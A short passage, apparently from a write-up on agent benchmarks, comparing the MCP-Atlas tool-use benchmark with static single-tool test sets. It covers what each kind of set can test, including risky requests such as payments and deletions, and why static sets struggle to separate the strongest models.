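MCP-Atlas doesn't test whether a model can recognize that no tool fits and refuse, because experts checked that every task is solvable with the tools provided. A static test set can test this by removing the right tool from the list. It can also include requests that would be risky to run on a real service, such as payments and deletions, because the model only names the tool without running it.

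Static single-tool sets are less useful for ranking the strongest models as agents. If Opus 4.7 fails only about 4 in 1,000 MCP-Atlas tasks because it chose the wrong tool, it and the closest competing models will probably score near the maximum on a set with short lists of distinct tools. Separating these models would require long lists that include similar tools, and each similar tool adds another label for people to check.
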